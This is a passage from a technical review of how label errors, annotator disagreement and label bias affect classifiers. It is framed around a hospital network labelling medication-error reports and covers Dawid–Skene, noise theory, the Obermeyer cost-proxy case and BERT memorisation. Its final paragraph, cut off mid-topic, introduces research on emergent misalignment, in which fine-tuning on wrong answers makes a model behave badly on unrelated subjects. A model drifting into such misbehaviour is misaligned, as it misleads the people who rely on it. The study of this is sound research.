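The researchers also measured how "learnable" each consultant's grades were by training a model on some of them and testing how well it predicted the rest. F1 scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. C2 and C8 were among the most learnable consultants but graded very differently. C2 gave two records a grade of C and six an E, while C8 gave 22 a C and one an E. The kappa between the models trained on their grades was 0.27. Each consultant seems to have followed a fairly regular rule of his or her own, but learnability is only indirect evidence of consistency because nobody graded the same record twice.

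Combining all eleven consultants' grades by majority vote didn't help. A model trained on the result had an F1 of 0.254 on the Bern records. When only consultants with a learnability above 0.7 had a vote, the F1 rose to 0.438, higher than that of almost every individual consultant's model. Sylolypavan and colleagues therefore recommend checking learnability before taking a vote.

The evidence for this advice is weak. The Bern records included whether each patient left alive or died, but no consultant had graded them. The researchers counted A as correct for every patient about to leave and E for every patient about to die, so any B, C or D counted as wrong. This favours consultants who used the ends of the scale. A model that graded every record A would have scored 0.5 and beaten both majority models. In a second test, with five hours of readings for each patient, the correlation between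 learnability and performance was 0.64 with one set of cut-offs between grades and −0.51 with another.

Sixty records are also very few for learning five grades. A handful of different labels could change a model trained on so little data, so the small training set may explain some of the disagreement between the models. It can't explain all of it, because the consultants' own grades for the 60 records differed about as much.

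### Settling disagreements

A majority vote is the simplest way to turn several labels into one. If three pharmacists each label 90% of reports correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 97% of the time. The gain disappears if they all make the same mistakes. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that, on contentious questions, voting systematically under-represents the views of minority annotators.

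In adjudication, either a senior colleague decides the label or the experts decide it through discussion. If a senior colleague decides, that person's habits determine the labels for exactly those reports on which people differ. Sylolypavan and colleagues doubt that intensive care has experts who are reliably better than everyone else, but they couldn't check whether seniority helped because their data were anonymous.

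Discussion takes longer but can also improve the codebook. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two experts who met weekly for six months to label tutoring transcripts, discuss their disagreements and revise their rules. The researchers then tested a faster method, in which six language models labelled 6,595 remarks using the earliest codebook, and experts labelled and explained a selection of the cases where the models disagreed strongly. A language model rewrote the codebook from those explanations. With the new version, models matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% with the six-month codebook. The experts already knew the task, so a new team might gain less.

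The Dawid–Skene algorithm, from 1979, gives more weight to reliable annotators without anyone knowing the right answers. It needs several labels per item and works as follows:

1. Estimate the probability of each answer for every report from the share of votes it received.
2. Treat those probabilities as the truth and work out how often each annotator says "yes" when the answer is yes, and how often when it is no. Also estimate how common each answer is.
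3. Use these rates to recalculate the probabilities for every report.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the algorithm estimates that 10% of reports involve an error. One pharmacist says "yes" to 90% of the reports with an error and 1% of those without. Two less careful colleagues each say "yes" to 60% and 10%, respectively. For one report, the first pharmacist says "yes" and the other two say "no". The weight for yes is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0144, and the weight for no is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0073. The probability of yes is therefore 0.0144 / 0.0217, or 66%, so the algorithm favors the careful pharmacist's answer over the majority's.

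The calculation assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If most of them make the same mistake, the algorithm treats it as the correct label and gives a low reliability score to the annotators who got it right.

REALM, which Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, introduce, estimates reliability while it trains the model. It gives each annotator *i* a reliability *β*ᵢ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the *β*ⱼ for difficult items) and calculates the probability of that annotator's label as

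*β*ᵢ*p* + (1 − *β*ᵢ)/*K*

Here *p* is the model's probability for the label and *K* is the number of categories. The second term represents random guessing. With two categories, raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the penalty by 1.32 if the annotator's reliability is 0.9, but by only 0.14 if the reliability is 0.1. Labels from unreliable annotators therefore have little influence on the model's weights. Unlike Dawid–Skene, REALM can work with a single label per item.

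Ghiasvand and colleagues used a small language model to compare the methods on four sets of labels. The table gives the model's accuracy when it had every annotator's labels.

| Task | All labels count equally | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
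| Emotions | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

The researchers chose the best and worst annotators from each project, which makes weighting look more useful than it would be with an ordinary team. In the emotions task, the annotators were trained raters of similar quality, and no method had a clear advantage. The hospital's pharmacists are probably more like these raters. REALM also has trouble estimating reliability when there are only two possible answers. In one simulation, it gave a reliability of 0.28 to an annotator who was right 90% of the time. The network would probably gain more from improving its codebook than from weighting.

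### Keeping the disagreement

The network could also train on the pharmacists' disagreement. If two of three pharmacists say "yes", the training label becomes two-thirds "yes" and the penalty is −[⅔ ln *p* + ⅓ ln(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the model's probability for "yes". The penalty is lowest when *p* is ⅔, so the model learns to give contested reports a middling probability.

One argument for keeping every annotator's label is that disagreement carries information about the item. Brown and colleagues had three language models label texts for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. Disagreement among the human annotators was by far the best predictor of whether a model would match any one of them, ahead of the annotator's gender, race or education. Keeping every label also makes tests more informative. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that a single reference label can't show whether a model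 is wrong or agrees with a minority of physicians.

However, a two-to-one split may just be a slip, and training on it would preserve the mistake as if it were an opinion. Three labels aren't enough to tell a slip from an opinion, and they cost three times as much as one. Even when annotators disagree consistently, that doesn't prove both sides have a point. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut, or differ because some know the subject better. Several of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees believed that some of their items were ambiguous but still needed one label for each. A hospital manager who wants to count medication errors also needs one label per item.

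One label is enough for most medication errors because they are matters of fact, such as whether a patient received ten times the prescribed dose. The warfarin case is harder. A rule in the codebook would make the labels consistent, but the rule could still be wrong. The network can at least store each pharmacist's original answer alongside the agreed one. This takes almost no extra effort, and when the model's answer later differs from the agreed one, someone can check whether the pharmacists had originally agreed.

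## Random label errors and label bias

Two pharmacists can agree about a report and both be wrong. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that even carefully made reference labels may contain errors. How much harm these errors do depends largely on which reports are mislabelled.

A random label error is a wrong label that occurs independently of the item's content, as when a pharmacist clicks the wrong button on one report in fifty. Label bias is a pattern of errors in which certain kinds of item get wrong labels in the same direction. Pharmacists have this bias if they regard missed doses as a nursing matter and answer "no" whenever a patient missed one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) studies the outlines that people draw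 on medical images. Annotators often draw them too wide or too tight when the contrast is low, as it can be with certain skin tones.

### What label bias is not

An unrepresentative sample differs from label bias because its labels can all be correct. If the hospital's 600 training reports came only from surgical wards, the model would learn little about reports from psychiatric wards, and the network would need more of them. To correct label bias, the network would instead need to relabel the reports it already has. Both problems can occur together. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that skin-disease models trained mostly on light skin do worse on darker skin, and that the dermatologists who label the training images are also less accurate on darker skin. Collecting more images of dark skin would make the sample more representative but would not correct the labeling errors.

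Class imbalance means that one answer is much rarer than the other. Only 60 of the 600 training reports involve a medication error because such errors are uncommon, not because the labels are wrong. Fang and colleagues advise balancing the categories in a test set, but a set with 500 "yes" and 500 "no" reports would not represent the network's archive even if every label were right.

In statistics, an estimator is biased if its average over many samples differs from the true value. Label bias often causes this, but not always. Suppose pharmacists label 1,000 reports, of which 100 involve a medication error. If they overlook 20 missed doses and wrongly mark 20 unavoidable allergic reactions as errors, they still count 100 errors. If they mislabel 10% of the reports at random, they miss on average 10 of the 100 errors and wrongly mark 90 of the other 900 reports, so they count 180. Random label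 errors can therefore distort a total more than label bias does.

### Equal error rates

Reports leave things out, so even a perfect reader often can't be certain what happened. Let *η* be the probability that a report with a given text truly involves a medication error. The best rule is to answer "yes" when *η* is above ½. If experts flip every label with probability *e*, the probability that the report's label is "yes" becomes

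*η̃* = (1 − *e*)*η* + *e*(1 − *η*)

The first term covers errors that the experts label correctly, and the second covers other reports that they mark by mistake. Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

*η̃* − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*η* − ½)

When *e* is below ½, the factor 1 − 2*e* is positive, so *η̃* is above ½ exactly when *η* is. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that a model that learned *η̃* perfectly would give the same answers as one trained on correct labels. With *e* = 0.1, a true probability of 0.8 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.3 becomes 0.34.

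At *e* = 0.1, the experts would correctly mark 54 of the 60 medication errors in the training set and wrongly mark 54 of the other 540 reports. The best rule would stay the same even though half of the "yes" labels would be wrong.

The error rate can also vary between reports, since the equation applies to each one separately. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) cites a proof that the best rule stays the same if the error rate depends on the item but not on the true answer. Labels for badly written reports could be wrong 40% of the time without changing the best rule, provided the mistakes are equally likely in both directions.

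With more categories, an even larger share of the labels can be wrong. If wrong labels are spread evenly over the other categories, the right label remains the most common until the share of wrong labels reaches (*c* − 1)/*c*, where *c* is the number of categories. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) puts this threshold at 99.9% for 1,000 categories. More generally, the best rule stays the same under any errors that don't change which category is most likely, according to *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024).

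These results describe what a model could learn from unlimited labels. With only 600, random errors make the model less accurate, and *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) helps to estimate by how much. It defines the relative signal strength of a yes/no label as (*η̃* − ½)/(*η* − ½), which here equals 1 − 2*e*. In its worst-case bound, the extra error from having only *n* labels is proportional to 1/[(1 − 2*e*)√*n*]. By that measure, 600 labels with 10% flipped are equivalent to 384 correct ones, and 600 with 20% flipped are equivalent to 216. The bound is only a rough guide to what happens in practice.

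### When experts miss errors more often than they invent them

Pharmacists are more likely to overlook a medication error in a long report than to see one that isn't there. Suppose they miss true errors at rate *a* and wrongly mark other reports at rate *b*, with *a* + *b* below 1. Then

*η̃* = (1 − *a*)*η* + *b*(1 − *η*) = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*η*

A model trained on these labels still answers "yes" when *η̃* is above 0.5. Solving for *η* shows that this now happens only when

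*η* > (0.5 − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derive this shifted cut-off in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. If the pharmacists miss 30% of errors and never mark one that isn't there, the cut-off is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. If they miss none but wrongly mark 10% of other reports, it is 0.44.

| True probability of an error | Probability of a "yes" label (*a* = 0.3, *b* = 0) | Best answer | Model's answer |
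|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.67 | yes | yes |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | yes | yes |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | yes | no |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | yes | no |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | no | no |

The network misses reports with a true probability between 0.50 and 0.71, which suggest a medication error but don't establish one. In one such report, a nurse finds a patient on insulin confused at 6 a.m., with low blood sugar, and two colleagues have each signed for the evening dose. The patient may have received the dose twice, or one colleague may have signed in the wrong place. The network still catches a report that plainly describes a tenfold overdose, because pharmacists label such reports "yes" 70% of the time.

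In the lost group, the model does much worse than the pharmacists whose labels trained it. Of 1,000 reports with a true probability of 0.6, about 600 involve an error. The pharmacists would find 420 of these and the model none. On the plain reports, the pharmacists would still miss 30% of the errors, while the model could find them all. The model's misses are therefore concentrated in the vague reports, whereas the pharmacists' misses were spread across every kind of error.

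Natarajan and colleagues prove that lowering the model's cut-off from 0.5 to (1 − *a* + *b*)/2, which is 0.35 in this example, restores the best rule. This correction works because *η̃* rises with *η*, so the model still ranks the reports correctly. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) applies the idea to particle physics and likewise notes that the only difficulty is finding the threshold.

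Finding it requires *a* and *b*, which can't be worked out from the labels. A score of 0.42 could mean a true probability of 0.42 with no errors missed, or 0.6 with 30% missed. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that in most classification problems the labels alone can't determine the best rule. A senior panel could recheck some of the labels, but it would have to recheck a lot of them. If 30% of errors were missed, 18 of the 558 "no" labels in the training set would be wrong. A panel that rechecked 200 of the "no" labels at random would expect to find about six wrong ones, too few to estimate the miss rate precisely.

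### When experts always mislabel one kind of report

Suppose missed doses make up a fifth of medication errors, which is 10,000 of the 500,000 reports and about 12 of the 600 in the training set. Suppose also that the pharmacists label every one "no". For these reports *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so *η̃* is 0 however plainly the nurse describes what happened. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 won't recover them, because a well-trained model ranks them with the reports least likely to involve an error. Even if the model made no other mistakes, it would find only 40,000 of the 50,000 errors.

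A model trained on fewer reports might label missed doses more accurately. "Patient did not receive the charted dose" resembles reports of doses that were too small, which the pharmacists label "yes", so a model that has seen only 12 missed doses may label some others correctly by accident. With 6,000 training reports, it would see about 120 missed doses, all labelled "no", and could learn to tell them apart from doses that were too small and so repeat the pharmacists' mistake more consistently.

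The bound from Zhu and colleagues has a separate term for this. Leaving out some smaller factors, a model's extra error is at most

*ε* + *C*/(*κ*√*n*)

Here *ε* is the share of items for which the labels favour the wrong answer or barely favour the right one. *κ* is the minimum signal strength on the remaining items, and *C* depends on how flexible the model is. Suppose the second term is 6 percentage points with 600 labels. It falls to 3 with 2,400 labels and 1.5 with 9,600, but *ε* stays at 2 points because missed doses are 2% of all reports. Those reports are a fifth of the medication errors, so the loss is more serious than 2 points of accuracy may seem. Testing against labels from the same pharmacists would not reveal it.

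A better training method is not guaranteed to fix this. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a yes/no question, no method can guarantee an extra error below *ε*/2 on every problem of this kind. Im and Grigas find a similar limit and conclude that the developer needs either some correct labels or strong assumptions about the data. Parikh and colleagues explain that standard corrections for wrong labels fail here because these corrections assume that the errors are unrelated to the content.

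Label bias can make a model get every report of a certain kind wrong, even if experts mislabel only some of them. If pharmacists mislabel a fraction *a* of the reports that leave no doubt that a patient missed a dose, then *η* is 1 and *η̃* is 1 − *a* for those reports. A model that always predicts the label pharmacists are most likely to give will get all of these reports right if *a* is 40% and all of them wrong if *a* is 60%.

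### Accurate labels for the wrong question

A proxy label correctly records something other than what its users want to know. The hospital network could skip expert labelling and use the category that staff ticked on the incident form. Staff may tick "falls" when a patient fell after a double dose of sedative. The label accurately records what they ticked, so checking it against the form would reveal no error.

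*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case of label bias, a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Race was not an input. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

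The algorithm predicted cost fairly for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But the scores badly understated Black patients' need relative to White patients'. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and blood sugar than White patients with the same score.

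This happened because the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to factors including transport and childcare barriers, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

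The researchers tested whether the label was responsible by training three new models that differed only in the outcome they were trained to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
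| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ only modestly in how well they capture costs or illness, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting an index of health and cost instead of cost alone cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

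Doctors made the final decision on many enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

When a model is trained on a proxy label, adding information about patients can make it worse at selecting those who need care. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the same data to train two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past spending, race, age and sex. The other had only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients. Past spending helps to predict future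 spending, but it also reflects unequal access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise leaving out an input if its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs after accounting for the other inputs.

### Bias that depends on who labels

Some label bias comes from annotators' assumptions about the writer. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises research on how this affects African American English. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that features of the dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. In a 2022 follow-up, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way.

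The 2019 study also found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. This suggests that some of the bias came from missing context, which a codebook can supply.

Recent models still have the problem. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used encoder model, scored text in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in standard American English. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 generative models from nine organisations. All 19 rated text in the dialect as less professional, and 18 rated it as more toxic. The paper attributes this to attitudes in the models' training data. Replacing expert labels with a prompt therefore does not guarantee unbiased labels, because a model can acquire the bias in pre-training.

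Brown and colleagues found that an annotator's race, gender and education made little difference to how often the models agreed with that person. The models were slightly closer to White annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but slightly closer to non-White annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. These results don't rule out dialect bias, because they compare groups of annotators, while the dialect studies compared kinds of text. If annotators of every group penalise a dialect, a model can agree with all of them equally and still be biased against the people who write in it.

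### Bias or a different definition?

Calling a label biased assumes that there is a right answer, but sometimes people define the concept differently, a possibility that Chew and colleagues include in their equation. Obermeyer and colleagues call even the cost label a reasonable choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money.

This objection is strongest where the codebook doesn't cover a case. If it doesn't mention missed doses, pharmacists who leave them out have made a choice, and the network should settle the question with a rule. Once the codebook includes missed doses, "no" is the wrong label for them, however many pharmacists prefer it. The cost label is also wrong by this standard, because the algorithm's stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs.

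When no rule can fully define a concept like offensiveness, researchers can check whether the labels depend on something that should be irrelevant, such as the writer's dialect. Annotators who held a different but consistent view of what is offensive would have had little reason to change their labels after learning the writer's dialect.

Some cases still have no agreed label, such as the bleeding patient on warfarin. If the training labels follow one pharmacist's view of that case, the model will tend to apply that view to every similar report in the archive. The network should therefore publish its definition of a medication error alongside the total.

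## What models learn from wrong labels

The third premise is that training passes on the pharmacists' judgement but not their mistakes. The formulas for random errors and label bias describe a model that has learned the probability of each label perfectly. A real model starts from pre-trained weights and is trained on only a few hundred labels, so the effect of a wrong label also depends on how long training lasts.

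### Patterns first, exceptions later

A training set might contain 100 similarly worded reports of a tenfold overdose. The correct label for all of them is "yes", but tired pharmacists labelled ten "no" by mistake. Each "yes" label pushes the model's probability of "yes" up and each "no" label pushes it down, with a strength of 1 minus the probability the model gave to that label. When the model puts "yes" at 50%, the 90 correct labels push up with a total strength of 45 and the ten wrong ones push down with 5. The upward and downward pushes balance at 90%, where 90 × 0.1 equals 10 × 0.9. The model then answers "yes" to all 100 reports, including the ten that the pharmacists got wrong.

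At this point, each wrong label adds 2.30 to the penalty and each correct one adds 0.11, so the ten wrong labels account for about 70% of the remaining penalty. The model can reduce the penalty further only by learning details that set those ten reports apart, such as a ward's name or a typing error. This is slow because the model must learn different details for each report. With enough passes it still memorises them, and it may then mislabel new reports that share them.

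Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, observed this order in BERT. They trained it to find names of people, places and organisations in text, after randomly shuffling up to half of the training labels. Training went through three phases:

1. **Fitting.** Scores on the training text and on separate text both rose quickly as BERT learned general patterns.
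2. **Settling.** Both scores stayed almost level for several passes through the data. BERT matched the wrong labels less often than random guessing would have.
3. **Memorisation.** BERT began to reproduce the wrong labels, and its score on separate text fell.

With 30% of the labels wrong, BERT's score in the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with the original labels. The phase became shorter as the share of wrong labels grew. A model with the same design but random starting weights had no settling phase, so Tänzer and colleagues attribute the phase to pre-training. A pre-trained image model also lacked the phase and started memorising wrong labels immediately.

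Early stopping takes advantage of this order. The developer sets aside some labelled reports, tests the model on them during training and keeps the version with the best score. If a share *e* of the yes/no labels on these reports is also wrong at random, a model with true accuracy *A* scores *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*A* on average. With 10% wrong labels, a model that is 95% accurate scores 86% and one that is 90% accurate scores 82%, so the more accurate version still scores higher. But if the pharmacists always label missed doses "no", the score rises as the model learns to do the same, and early stopping keeps the version that has learned it.

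The tendency that leads a model to ignore scattered wrong labels also leads it to ignore correct labels on rare cases. Tänzer and colleagues removed most examples of one type of name from the training text and found that BERT needed about 25 examples before it predicted that type at all, and about 100 before its score levelled off. On a biomedical dataset, it needed nearly 50 before it made any such predictions. The hospital's 600 training reports may include only four or five in which a patient received someone else's medicine. These share the label "yes" with other medication errors, which should help, but the model may still treat them as noise.

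### When the errors follow a rule

If all ten wrong labels had been on examples about missed doses, that shared detail would have distinguished them from the other examples. They would all have pushed the same weights in the same direction, and the model could have learned the exception during the fitting phase, too soon for early stopping to prevent it.

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, compared random label errors with errors made by rules. For the random errors, they changed labels on English news stories sorted into four topics. For the rule-based errors, they used Hausa and Yorùbá news headlines that a program had labelled from word lists. One rule labelled any headline that named an African country or capital "Africa". People had also labelled the same headlines correctly. Agro and Aldarmaki (2023), in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT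 Text Classification*, repeated the Hausa and Yorùbá tests and published the exact figures used in the table.

| News texts | Training texts | Wrong labels | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108,000 | 70%, random | about 10 points |
| Yorùbá | 1,340 | 33%, rule-based | 11.5 points |
| Hausa | 2,045 | 50%, rule-based | 35.7 points |

BERT could withstand 70% random errors because, with four topics, the correct label stays the most common until 75% are wrong.

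The comparison isn't quite fair, because even with 70% of its labels wrong, the English collection had over 32,000 correct ones, while the Hausa collection had about 1,000. But Zhu and colleagues have more direct evidence that the kind of error matters. When early stopping ended training, they compared the penalties for wrong and correct labels. With random errors, the wrong label had the higher penalty in over 90% of pairs. With rule-based errors, wrong and correct labels were much harder to tell apart by penalty, so BERT was learning both at about the same rate.

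This also limits what special training methods can do, since many of them identify wrong labels by their high penalties. None of the four methods that Zhu and colleagues tried on the rule-based labels beat ordinary training with early stopping by more than 1.5 points. Agro and Aldarmaki did slightly better with a method that trains two classifiers and relies on the examples where the two agree. It gained 2.3 points on Hausa and 3.4 on Yorùbá, a small part of the drop the wrong labels had caused. They found no significant gains from any method on labels designed to imitate human annotators' errors, possibly because some of the items were ambiguous.

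### How much error a newer encoder tolerates

Khan and Misri (2026), two Intel researchers, varied the amount and kind of label error while keeping the data the same in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They fine-tuned Laya, an encoder that reads a message and a multiple-choice question, then gives a probability for each option. Typical questions were which department should handle a message and how urgent it was. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the messages to fit chosen answers. It then answered each question without seeing the chosen answer, and the researchers kept only the messages for which the two answers matched. This left 2,818 messages for training and 1,065 for testing.

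They first measured how accuracy grows with the number of correct labels. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier that counts words and letter sequences.

| Training labels | Laya | Word-counting classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4% | – |
| 143 | 74.3% | 52.6% |
| 281 | 74.6% | 61.8% |
| 564 | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| 987 | 82.7% | 77.8% |
| 1,413 | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| 2,108 | 87.0% | 85.0% |
| 2,818 | 86.9% | 85.9% |

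Laya's advantage is large with a few hundred labels and nearly gone with 2,818. Some of the steps are too small to interpret, because two runs with 564 labels differed by 2.3 points when only the random seed changed. The seed also determined which 564 messages each run used.

Khan and Misri then replaced some of the 2,818 training labels with wrong ones and left the test labels unchanged. For random errors, the wrong label could be any other option. For "confusable" errors, it was always the option that models trained on correct labels most often mistook for the correct one. Questions about logging in, for example, got the label for password problems.

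| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | – |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | −0.2 |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | −3.4 |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | −8.7 |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | −7.4 |

The change at 10% is too small to detect, though the uncertainty allows a real loss of up to 1.7 points. At 20%, confusable errors reduced Laya's score by more than twice as much as random ones. The word-counting classifier lost 6.9 points to random errors and 10.1 to confusable ones. Laya's loss was half as large as the classifier's with random errors and about three-quarters as large with confusable ones.

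The researchers also estimated how many correct labels would have given the same accuracy. With 20% random errors, 2,818 labels were as useful as about 1,100 correct ones, or 39% of their number. With half as many labels and the same error rate, the proportion was 34%. Both are close to the 36% that the worst-case bound gives for a yes/no question, although most of Laya's questions had more options. With 20% confusable errors, 2,818 labels were only as useful as about 455 correct ones, or 16%.

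Random errors also did more harm when there were fewer labels. An error rate of 20% reduced performance by 5.6 points with 1,413 labels, compared with 3.4 points with 2,818. The hospital has only 600 labels, so it shouldn't assume that 10% random error would be harmless.

Wrong labels also lowered Laya's confidence relative to its accuracy. Its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy when the labels were correct, and 24.3 points below when 40% had random errors. Part of this shift may come from the last stage of training, which adjusts the probabilities using some of the same faulty labels.

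Khan and Misri acknowledge several limits of their study. A language model wrote and labelled all the data, the test messages came from the same source as the training messages, and they ran each error rate only once. They chose the confusable options by looking at mistakes on the test messages, which may exaggerate the difference between confusable and random errors. They also say their results are not evidence about human labels, because people's errors depend on the item in ways that neither kind of artificial error imitates.

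One of their checks suggests that real disagreements lie between the two kinds. A second language model, from a different family, disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 33 of these cases it chose a different option from a list, and in 16 of those it chose the confusable one. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have picked the confusable one about nine times.

### Flipped labels in generative models

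The same weakness appears in generative models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three such models to classify reviews as positive or negative, after randomly flipping some of the training labels.

| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5B) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
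| Llama-2 (7B) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With unlimited data, a model could tolerate 40% flipped labels, but these three models lost 9 to 37 points. Under the worst-case bound, 100 labels with this error rate are only as useful as 4 correct ones.

The results do not worsen steadily as the share of wrong labels rises. Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with none. But on a question-answering task, it scored 85.7 with correct answers, 52.2 with 30% wrong and 73.9 with 40% wrong. Almost all of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

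The paper cites earlier research in which LoRA resisted wrong labels better than full fine-tuning, supposedly because training so few parameters leaves less room for memorising them. In the paper's own GPT-2 test, LoRA showed no such benefit, reaching 73.9% with 40% of labels flipped, compared with 75.5% for full fine-tuning.

### Errors that reappear in the same places

A model trained on wrong labels may score lower because it has copied the labeller's mistakes or because it makes new ones, and the score alone doesn't show which. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had large language models mark names and other terms in training texts and trained a smaller encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, on the results. They then had both the labeller and the encoder mark the same test texts and compared where their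 mistakes fell.

| Encoder's mistake | Share at places where the labeller also erred |
|---|---|
| Marked only part of a name, or too much | 81% |
| Missed a name | 79% |
| Marked something that isn't a name | 63% |
| Gave a name the wrong type | 55% |

Models reproduced omissions more consistently than most other label errors. This is a problem for the hospital, because its pharmacists are more likely to overlook a medication error than to mark one that isn't there. Some of the overlap between label errors and model errors may arise because difficult names are hard for any model. An encoder trained on correct labels would also have made some mistakes in the same places, but Merdjanovska and colleagues don't report how many.

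Their overall scores show that the labels did hold the encoder back. The table gives F1 on four datasets.

| Dataset | Labeller | Encoder trained on its labels | Encoder trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| NoiseBench | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

The encoder could have done 9 to 17 points better with correct labels, but it stayed within about three points of its labeller.

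NoiseBench also includes labels made by human experts, the closest parallel to the pharmacists. These labels had an F1 of 94.3 against the corrected reference labels, and nearly three-quarters of the experts' mistakes were names given the wrong type. Training on the experts' labels instead of the corrected ones lowered XLM-RoBERTa's F1 from 94.8 to 90.2, and that of a smaller encoder, DistilBERT, from 89.9 to 85.9. Labels that fell 5.7 points short of a perfect F1 therefore lowered the models' F1 by 4 to 4.6 points. NoiseBench draws on the same collection of texts in which Tänzer and colleagues found that 30% random errors lowered BERT's performance by only 0.9%. The two studies used different models and counted errors differently, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that experts' mistakes are far from random.

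Merdjanovska and colleagues tried to solve the problem by leaving a label out of the penalty during training when the encoder's prediction differed from the label and its confidence was low. They tested six versions of this method. On labels from language models, the best version for each dataset raised F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points. On the experts' labels, the best version raised F1 by half a point with DistilBERT, and no version beat ordinary training with XLM-RoBERTa. Leaving out exactly the wrong labels would have restored almost all of the lost performance, but that requires knowing which labels are wrong.

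### Damage outside the task

When experts write full answers instead of choosing labels, wrong answers in the training data can also change how a generative model behaves on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers about coding, finance, health or law, with 10% to 90% of the answers in each set wrong. They then asked the models questions on other subjects and had a language model judge the replies.

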